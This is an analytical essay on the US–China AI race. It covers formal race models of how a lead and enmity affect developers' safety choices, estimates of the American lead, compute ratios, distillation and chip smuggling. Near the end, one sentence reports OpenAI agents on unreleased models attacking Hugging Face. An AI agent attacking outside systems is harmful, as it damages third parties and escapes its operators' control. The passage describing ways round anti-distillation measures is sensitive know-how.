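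The comparison with AI is weaker than it first looks. The missiles mostly didn't exist, whereas Chinese companies publish capable models that anyone can test. The main dispute about AI is over what Beijing intends, which satellite photographs can't settle. Kennedy said that the United States was behind, which turned out to be false. Today's advocates mostly say that it is ahead but could lose its lead, a claim that is hard to disprove because any country can lose a lead. Finally, Khrushchev claimed to have the weapons Americans feared, while most of the bold promises about superintelligence come from American companies.

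### Telling motive from truth

The claim that the United States must keep its lead in AI can benefit the people who make it and still be true, just as a drug company can profit from warning about a disease that is in fact dangerous. AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms". The companies' interest in the framing is a good reason to check what they say, but it isn't evidence of what China is doing.

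Exaggeration is easiest to check in statements specific enough to be wrong. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. This is the most damaging example, because Altman allegedly described a particular project and there seems to be no evidence that it existed. Wang's spending figure is harder to judge. If he meant all spending on AI, it is hard to believe, since Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI while Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion. If he meant military spending, outsiders can't easily check it.

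Another test is to ask whether a company would want the same thing if China had no AI industry. OpenAI would still want to train on copyrighted material, and Zuckerberg would still have opposed limits on facial recognition, so China may be an extra reason for these requests but probably isn't the main one. Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies is better evidence of sincerity, because it costs Anthropic sales.

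The critics should face the same questions. If Washington stopped worrying about a race, Nvidia would sell more chips and Beijing would face fewer restrictions. The head of the American Edge Project has accused Chinese propagandists of encouraging Americans to oppose data centers. If he were right, that would show that Beijing benefits from American restraint, but restraint could still be wise.

The most useful evidence would be China's own actions, since they can be assessed without trusting anyone in the American debate. A state-led attempt to build AGI would probably require Beijing to gather its best chips into a few large projects. Transformer found no concerted move to do so. If intelligence agencies found such a project, which would be hard to hide from them, the claim would be much stronger, even though companies have used it to sell things for years.

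## Does a bigger lead make developers more careful?

The case for a lead that leaves room for caution depends on the prediction that a developer well ahead of its rivals will take more care than one with a rival close behind. Anthropic makes the same prediction when it warns about neck-and-neck competition. Nobody can test this directly on superintelligence, but researchers have used mathematical models of races for dangerous technologies to work out what must be true for the prediction to hold.

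### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, for example, the chance of disaster is 30 percent.

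A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how bad each team thinks it is for another to win. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Bessent's warning that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China pulled away implies an e close to 1.

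Now suppose there are only two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. How careful the leader can be depends on what the follower would do in response:

1. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) on average.
2. To win instead, the follower has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions. Its own safety has to be just below s − d, so winning is worth almost s − d.
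3. The follower therefore stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants as much safety as possible, because a disaster would ruin it too. But if its safety level went above d/e, the follower would overtake it. So it chooses d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1, which is the paper's result.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive the same formula as a special case of a more general model. They also find that the follower's safety is (1 − e) times the leader's. Unless the lead is big enough for complete safety, the two scores are then equal, so the leader would lose if it took any more care.

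With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader tried a safety of 0.5, the follower could get 0.25 by losing or almost 0.3 by winning, so it would overtake. The table shows what happens when the lead doubles.

| | Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
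| Lead doubles | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Lead doubles, enmity rises somewhat | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 43% |
| Lead and enmity both double | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

The second row illustrates the case for a lead. The last row supports the case against the rhetoric, because a campaign that wins the larger lead by convincing everyone that losing would be intolerable does not improve safety. In general, a larger lead improves safety only if it grows proportionally more than enmity does.

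Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead matches the worst case in the model, an enmity of 1, where a rival considers losing as bad as a disaster. The follower then takes no precautions, and the leader can slow down for safety by exactly its lead. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can slow down by twice its lead because the follower also takes some precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues don't convert leads into months. As a rough illustration, if complete safety delayed a developer by two years, the upper end of the extra time Amodei wants, a six-month lead would be 0.25 in their model. The leader's safety would then be 0.5 at an enmity of 0.5, but only 0.25 at an enmity of 1.

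### Whose enmity matters

The paper assumes every team has the same enmity, but its derivation uses only the follower's. If the United States is ahead, its caution is limited by how bad Beijing thinks an American victory would be. American officials who describe defeat as the end of everything are mostly talking to other Americans, and in this model that alone wouldn't make the United States less careful. It would if it persuaded Beijing that an American victory would be just as final for China. Promises of "dominance" seem more likely to do that than talk of a safety margin.

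In models where luck can decide the race, the leader's own enmity matters as well, because the leader might lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which competitors see coming second as infinitely bad. It argues that they will rationally drop their safety measures to go faster, contrary to the common intuition that a large enough catastrophe would deter everyone.

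The doubling of enmity in the example is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing in these units, or how much speeches and chip controls change it. The angry Chinese response to Amodei's September essay suggests they have some effect. But China had reasons to fear American dominance before any AI company talked about it, so enmity may already have been high.

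Armstrong and colleagues used their model to support a different policy from the one most advocates of a lead favor. They thought the importance of capability would be hard to change, since it depends largely on the technology. They considered enmity easier to influence, and suggested reducing it by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

### More teams and more information

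They also varied the number of teams and what each team knows. In this part of the model each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, and a higher maximum means that skill counts for more relative to corner-cutting. With an enmity of 1 and a maximum of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 0% | 60% |
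| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. When every team's capability is known, this is because the average gap between the best two teams shrinks as more teams compete. In this example it is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

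A less intuitive result is that the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would gain them anything. When enmity between teams is at its maximum, knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own, but at low enmity it can be safer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this last comparison also depends on luck. In the earlier model the higher score always wins, but in theirs the weaker performer sometimes wins. They use "decisiveness" to mean how reliably a small advantage wins the race. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a little corner-cutting is more likely to change the result. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.9, open information is riskier than secrecy only above a decisiveness of about 6. At that level, a developer wins about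 65 percent of the time if its performance advantage is a tenth of the performance it would give up to be completely safe.

When Sacks says that "every month counts," he is in effect claiming that the race is highly decisive. If officials wrongly believe this, they will accept risks that do little to improve their chances of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly warn about hype over rapid and certain progress.

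For a lead to make a developer more careful, the developer also has to know it is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases, including the missile gap, in which the country rushing to catch up was already ahead. A case chosen as an illustration doesn't test the theory, but this one is a reason to worry if nobody can measure the AI frontier well.

Another result partly supports Anthropic's fear of careless competitors. If autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, a democracy will take less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it responds when its rival cuts corners. The difference between regimes is an assumption, though, based on evidence that democracies try harder to avoid military casualties.

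### When the follower gambles

In the basic model, a larger gap never makes the race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), found conditions under which it does. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time and choose each period whether to deploy it or wait. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

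A follower that is far behind, or not very hostile, prefers to wait before deploying its technology. In that case a large gap is safer than a tie, as advocates of a lead would expect. But a hostile follower with a reasonable chance of winning will deploy technology it barely understands, because waiting probably means losing. The leader may then deploy early too, partly to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. A follower that caught up could compete with technology it understood better. So under these conditions, according to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, "the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up".

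China could fit either description. It is months behind and has capable models of its own, so it still has a chance of winning. Chip controls that pushed it a year or two back might make it give up on winning, or might leave it close enough to gamble. Stafford and colleagues' model doesn't measure the gap in months, so it can't be used to predict which would happen. They warn against using their results as a general reason to widen or narrow gaps, and think reducing enmity may work better.

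They also found that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent only the follower holds off, and above 20 percent both do. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore raise the overall danger, because both states would start deploying a version they had been avoiding. This complicates the proposal to share alignment methods with China. Small safety improvements might encourage deployment, although large enough ones would still reduce the risk, and at high enmity the states may deploy regardless.

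Roussel and colleagues found a similar problem in their 2026 preprint on a moratorium. Each state either pauses or races, and a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Suppose that only the winner benefits and that both states consider losing control twice as bad as a safe win is good. With fairly little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give the following:

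- If the states are level, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race. The chance of disaster is zero in the first case and 15 percent in the second.
- If one state has a gap of 0.2, enough to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it pauses whatever its rival does. The follower races whatever the leader does. It wins about 38 percent of the time, and the overall chance of disaster is about 6 percent.

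In this case, the lead makes the leader careful but the follower reckless. Because 6 percent is better than a mutual race and worse than a mutual pause, the gap helps if both states would otherwise have raced and hurts if both would otherwise have paused. If both thought losing control was four times as bad as a safe win is good, both would pause with the same gap. A lead is thus more useful against a rival that already fears superintelligence.

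The leader could also offer the follower a trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement, because each side may do better by keeping it. But when the rewards for being first are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. A lead that keeps growing might therefore make such a pact impossible.

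### When rivals can respond

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) published a model of pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. In the model, two companies can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed pace that is slower than the companies' top speed. Whenever the best AI is ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

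If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high enough, permanent racing is no longer stable, but pacing, which means going at the speed of safety research, still is. In between, both are stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. In one example, the leader can slow down until its rival catches up, which pays if both will then pace. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of initial profit by slowing down briefly and 0.3448 by racing from the start. Slowing down earns only about 1.5 percent less, but that is enough to make a purely profit-seeking company race.

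In the pacing outcome, a leader can use its entire lead for safety. If its AI isn't too far beyond what safety research can handle, it stops until the follower catches up, and then both continue at the safe pace. But if safety research is far behind, the leader keeps racing to protect its lead, even though it knows the danger. This is a serious problem for the argument that a lead makes developers more careful, because the leader gains less from stopping as the remaining safety work grows, even though the world then has a greater need for it to stop.

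Enmity also works differently in this model. In the model's simplest version, where the risk is the same however far AI is ahead of safety research, companies find pacing easier to sustain if each one's progress does more harm to the other. When both race, that harm cancels much of what each company gains, so each has less to lose by agreeing not to race. The rule that more enmity means less safety seems to require that neither side can respond to the other's choice.

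The two models also differ on whether information about rivals is dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a company can build up a lead in secret before its rival reacts. At moderate levels of risk, pacing breaks down if the delay between developing an AI model and revealing it is too long. They suggest that embedded evaluators could help by shortening that delay. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to how AI companies behave now, because they watch one another and release AI models every few months. The 2013 model might better describe the final stage of a race, when there is no time left to respond.

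### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a country as a single decision-maker, but by Amodei's figures, the leader's closest rival is usually another American company. Suppose that this rival is 0.05 behind with an enmity of 0.25, and a Chinese company is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.5. Under the basic model's condition, competition with the Chinese company would allow the leader a safety of 0.4, but competition with the American one allows only 0.2. Doubling the lead over China would therefore leave the leader's safety at 0.2.

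Other work supports this. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources toward speed. American law could remove the obstacle of competition between companies by binding them all at once, and the leader's caution could then depend on the gap with China. But politicians have rivals too, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a party facing an election may make choices that are bad for the country in the long run.

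The models also leave out copying. In the basic one, each team's capability is fixed, and in the others a follower learns at its own pace or chooses its own speed. Real followers copy the leader through distillation, published research and espionage. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two, but their model doesn't include spying. Copying makes a lead harder to build, since each advance by the leader also helps the follower. But it also means the leader loses less of its lead by slowing down, because a follower that depends on the leader's models slows down too.

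A follower that copies an AI's abilities may not copy the precautions around it. The basic model leaves out this danger because it assumes that only the winner builds anything. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race became more dangerous in a version of the model where the loser's safety also counts, because each side benefits less from its own caution and so invests less in it. A long American lead could still end in disaster if a careless developer reached the same capability two years later, unless the leader had used the time to find a defense.

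Finally, the leader in the basic model always uses its lead for safety, because it earns nothing by releasing a product early and has no use for a bigger lead. It also knows exactly how dangerous its AI is. A real company can turn a lead into revenue, and a real government can turn it into military power or keep it. Officials who doubt that AI could escape human control would see little reason to give up any of it for safety. Fudenberg and Koh include profits, and the leader in their model sometimes keeps racing, but they still assume that the leader understands the risk. American policy also doesn't define how large a lead must be before some of it can be used for safety. Under Sullivan's open-ended goal of 2022, any month given up for caution counts as a loss.

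## How large is the American lead, and what would slowing down cost?

Estimates made in 2026 put the American lead between almost nothing and about nine months. They differ partly because they measure different things and because the lead can change suddenly when a company releases a new model. What the United States would lose by slowing down also depends on how Chinese developers stay so close with so few chips, because much of what they rely on comes from the United States.

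### Months behind

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score for each model. For each day, it calculates how long ago the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and was never less than four. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

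This method measures a backward-looking gap, the time since American models were as good as Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 contrasts it with a forward-looking gap, the time China will need to match today's best American model. The forward-looking gap is more useful for thinking about a slowdown, but forecasting it requires guesses about chips, talent and how much AI speeds up research, so nearly everyone quotes the backward-looking one.

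The gap can also look very different from one month to the next. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June, so on that comparison Moonshot was little more than a month behind. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, ranked Kimi K3 third in the world that month. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind new American models, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch estimate that put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi K3 seems to have been a brief high point for China, with the usual gap returning within months.

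Two government institutes disagree about whether the American lead is shrinking. According to NDTV, the UK AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, a gap that had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The American testing center, CAISI, put DeepSeek's V4 model about eight months behind and thought the gap was growing. Their choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement. The British comparison apparently covered only hacking tasks, while CAISI included some tests that outsiders can't run.

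A commenter in the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* offered two explanations for CAISI's result. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to public tests, making it look better than it is, or the private tests, which only the American government can run, may favor American models. Private tests are better evidence of general ability because they are harder to train for, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

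These figures all compare publicly available models. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. The size of that adjustment is one writer's guess, but the lead is probably larger than these figures show.

### A gap of 2.7 percent

The 2.7 percent gap reported in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index makes the American lead look smallest. It is based on scores from Arena, a website that shows people two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which they prefer. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and ByteDance's best model scored 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026). The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of the ByteDance score.

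The percentage means very little, because only the difference between two Arena scores matters. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would fall to 1.6 percent even though no model had changed. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer Claude's answer about 56 percent of the time. Many of their questions may be easy enough for both models to answer well, so the votes may be a poor measure of how the models compare on hard research or long programming tasks.

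In July, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. A trend within one measure is more informative than a single figure. But gaps in test scores also shrink when the leading models approach full marks, so a smaller percentage doesn't necessarily mean the lead is fewer months.

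### Nine, eleven or sixteen times the compute

The American lead looks much larger in compute, although the published ratios count different things:

- About 9 to 1 is the ratio of all American AI compute to all Chinese AI compute in an October 2026 analysis by Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, for the research organization Forethought.
- About 11 to 1 is a forecast that Anthropic cites, and it assumes that Washington tightens its controls.
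- About 16 to 1 compares the top American AI companies with the top Chinese ones. It comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, and includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The ratio for new production is larger still, with the United States making about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, quotes an IFP forecast that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while American companies will make the equivalent of 6.89 million. China has more computing power than it produces because it gets most of its chips from American designers.

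China has trouble making its own AI chips, partly because it can't buy the best chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. It also lacks fast memory, and Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its AI chips this year. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers will probably prefer Western chips for at least a few more years.

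A country with a ninth of the compute can still train a model close to the frontier. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. The rest goes to experiments and serving customers. A Chinese company can put a large share of its chips into one model and do well on tests, but that leaves fewer chips to run the model for millions of users. This is one reason the American lead can be larger in chips than in test scores.

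### How Chinese developers stay close

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, is the most disputed method. It is especially useful now because American companies spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, and a follower can copy much of what it learned without running the trials. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from a stronger one.

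Anthropic says five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic has a stake in this claim because it wants Congress to outlaw the practice, but only it can count the messages. Some of the campaigns focused on programming, which is where China appears to have gained most and is also the skill that helps AI build better AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to resist by hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the amount of data collected by 90 to 99 percent, and it may give up 5 to 7 percent of its revenue as a result. It expects attackers to find ways around these measures. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct hidden reasoning from a question, its answer and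 a short summary. When Claude writes software on a customer's computer, the customer can also see each action it takes, even when its reasoning is hidden.

Besides legally buying weaker chips, Chinese companies get access to American hardware through smuggling and renting. In one smuggling case, people replaced the Nvidia labels on top chips with those of an invented brand. That network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. Renting is a bigger source of computing power, and until recently American rules did little to stop it. Tencent rents chips from Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented compute is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase, to use about 300 rented servers. They planned to fly home with the finished model.

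Enforcement can reduce this traffic. After the United States threatened to limit shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. In the autumn of 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, reportedly delayed releases because it had lost access to chips.

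Followers also benefit from coming later. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind the leader. American companies pay high prices for new training data and practice tasks, which suppliers often sell much more cheaply a few months later. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* argues that being months behind may therefore reflect late access to data rather than worse research. Ideas also spread, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release. Toner (2026) warned senators that Chinese companies can also obtain secrets through hacking and insiders, and that Washington shouldn't neglect those threats by concentrating on distillation.

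Copying doesn't account for all of China's progress in AI. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese researchers have made genuine innovations, which their American colleagues recognize. Independent start-ups rely on distillation more than the AI divisions of large technology companies, which can use data from their parent companies' other products, according to Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly argued that distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly allow ByteDance to pull ahead, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

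### How much copying is worth

IFP has tried to put a number on this. ChinaTalk gives its method in three steps:

1. The top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones.
2. Judging by how AI ability has risen with compute in the past, an advantage of that size should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Experiments with distillation, including DeepSeek's with its R1 model, suggest that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months.

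The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap that Epoch measures. According to 80,000 Hours, distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months, and four times as many chips, which is two doublings, would be worth 6.5 months.

The same rule makes the disagreement about compute ratios less important. The lead would be about 10 months at a ratio of 9 to 1, 11 months at 11 to 1, and 13 months at 16 to 1.

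The estimate relies on scarce evidence about distillation, and results from small models on mathematics tests may not hold for frontier models. Its match with Epoch's gap is also weaker support than it looks, because many things could explain why China is six months closer than its chips would suggest, including cheap data, theft, good engineering, and uncounted chips. ChinaTalk puts the total benefit of following at somewhat more than 6.5 months because distillation is only one part of it. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who starts from a gap of three to six months, estimates that it could almost double without distillation. That increase is proportionally similar to IFP's but smaller in months.

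The conversion from compute to months is also uncertain. A company with a sixteenth of the leader's compute can match a given ability once the compute needed for it has fallen sixteenfold. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this requirement might fall 60-fold a year. A commenter thought that figure too high but 3-fold a year too low. Leaving aside any growth in the follower's own compute, a 16-to-1 advantage would give a lead of about eight months at the 60-fold rate and 30 months at the 3-fold rate. That range includes IFP's 13 months but is too wide to confirm it.

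### What ordinary safety rules would cost

Most AI safety laws require much less of companies than slowing down would. In 2025, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of such laws in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He considered bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic dangers and report what they find.

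He began with two nonprofits that do similar tests on budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year, and assumed that a large company might spend $25 million. Training OpenAI's next major model would probably cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1 percent instead. He added another 1 percent for likely later requirements, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With that 2 percent added to costs, an American model that could have been 10 times as large as China's best would be about 9.8 times as large.

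By IFP's rule, the difference between 10 and 9.8 amounts to about three days. Even if the rules cost 10 percent, five times Alexander's estimate, the United States would lose about two weeks. He supports AI safety work and his inputs are rough, but his estimate would have to be far too low for these rules to seriously threaten the lead.

The estimate doesn't cover rules that mainly cause delay. A company that has to hold a model for 90 days before using it to build the next one may spend little money but lose up to three months. Alexander also separates safety rules for developers from laws such as Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which requires schools, hospitals and employers to assess their AI for discrimination every year. He thinks such laws could do more damage, because they discourage small organizations from using AI at all, while China hopes to win by using it widely.

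He also compares safety rules with chip policy. By IFP's figures, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and less than twice as much if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips to China. If the overall ratio of American to Chinese compute fell from 10 to 1.7, the United States would lose about eight months of its lead by IFP's rule. Someone who worries about losing a few days to safety testing has much more reason to worry about chip sales.

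### What slowing the frontier would cost

Pacing would reduce the American lead more than ordinary rules would, but two analyses from late 2026 conclude that the United States could tolerate the loss. Parrack assumes pacing is a good idea on safety grounds and considers only national security, while ChinaTalk examines how pacing would affect China's progress, so neither is a neutral test of whether pacing is wise.

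Parrack defines pacing as running frontier research below its top speed, for example by capping its compute, while companies keep selling and using AI. He argues that America's real advantage is its multiyear lead in compute, and that its lead of a few months in models matters less. American compute is spread over more companies, so a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. The extra chips let it run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but he estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives only about 1.9 times the research speed when both sides have equally capable AI.

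Those numbers fit a rule in which research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a lab needs four times the chips to work twice as fast. By that rule, an American lab could match its Chinese rival with about 29 percent of its own compute. If it used twice as much compute as the rival, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and have over 40 percent of its chips left for safety, security and customers.

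Parrack adds that the United States would keep its advantage in using AI. If China used half its compute for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China to run AI in businesses and the military. He argues that a slower pace might not even lose time, since OpenAI has lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a canceled release. That may well be true of OpenAI, but the country probably lost less than the company did, as with Anthropic's six-week delay.

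One kind of policy ChinaTalk considers would limit the inputs to research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate it. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the lead but not eliminate it, because each step up in ability takes many times more compute than the last. IFP's rule gives a rough estimate of the loss. If American companies gave up half their compute, their compute advantage would fall from 16:1 to 8:1, and the lead it supports would fall from 13 months to a little under 10.

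The other policy lets companies keep building but makes them hold new models longer before release. If copying saves Chinese companies six months and American companies delay their releases by six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of material to copy. Public models from both countries then arrive later, while the American companies' internal lead stays the same or grows. The American companies would lose some revenue, but ChinaTalk doesn't expect all of it to go to Chinese competitors.

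Delaying a release gives up little of the lead because it doesn't slow development, but for the same reason it does little about dangers inside the companies. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on unreleased models. A delay protects the lead only if China can't steal what the companies are holding back. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND report to argue that American labs are not on course to keep out a hostile government's spies, and sees pacing partly as a way to gain time for better security.

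### An illustration

The usual argument against pacing is that China would continue at full speed. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and slows to half speed, while China doesn't slow. The lead then shrinks by half a month each month, and China catches up after 14 months.

If half of China's progress comes from following the United States, and that half slows in step with American progress, China moves at three-quarters speed. The speeds in this table are invented to show how the result changes, and nobody has measured them.

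| American speed | Chinese speed | Months until the two are level | Extra months for safety work by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Full | 14 | 7 |
| Half | Three-quarters | 28 | 14 |
| Half | Half | Never | No limit |

The last column gives the calendar time minus the months of progress the United States made. In the top row it equals the lead, which is the limit Amodei sets on how far democracies can slow down alone. In the middle row it is twice the lead and falls within the extra year or two he wanted for alignment research.

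The middle row may be too generous, because IFP estimates that copying closes half the gap, not that it provides half of China's progress each year. But copying helps less as the follower gets closer, so the last few months might take longer to close than the table implies. To move ahead, Chinese companies would need to do more of the research themselves, with fewer chips.

The effect on the lead also depends on the form of the limit. In the example, the United States slows to a fixed speed, so the lead keeps shrinking for as long as China is faster. If American companies instead gave up half their compute but kept adding chips as fast as before, they would fall back by about three months and then advance at their old rate. A cap on compute that never rose would be more dangerous than either, because China would gain with every chip it added.

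### What could make slowing more expensive

All of these estimates depend on the United States keeping a large advantage in compute. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that limits on chipmaking tools have significantly slowed the growth of China's chip industry, but limits on chips have not stopped Chinese companies from building very competitive models. The controls also depend on politics. The advantage could shrink quickly if, during an American slowdown, Beijing let its companies buy the H200 chips that Trump has already approved.

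Stopping distillation would lengthen the American lead, perhaps by several months, but it would also leave China less dependent on American releases, so an American slowdown would slow China less. In the illustration, ending copying completely would lower China's normal speed, but that speed would no longer fall when the United States slowed down. An expert quoted in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* thinks the United States probably can't fully prevent copying, and recommends cutting China off from American computing power so that it can't make good use of what it copies.

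China could also gather its chips in one place. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects Beijing to create clusters of more than 100,000 chips so that at least one Chinese lab has nearly as much compute for training as an American one. American companies compete with one another and can't easily pool their chips. But concentrating chips probably wouldn't be enough by itself, because if four American companies shared the 9-to-1 advantage equally, each would have more than twice as much compute as all of China. China would also have to take those chips away from companies that use them to serve customers. Huawei's output might eventually narrow the gap, though AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, will still be behind in 2027 and 2028, the years the project considers crucial.

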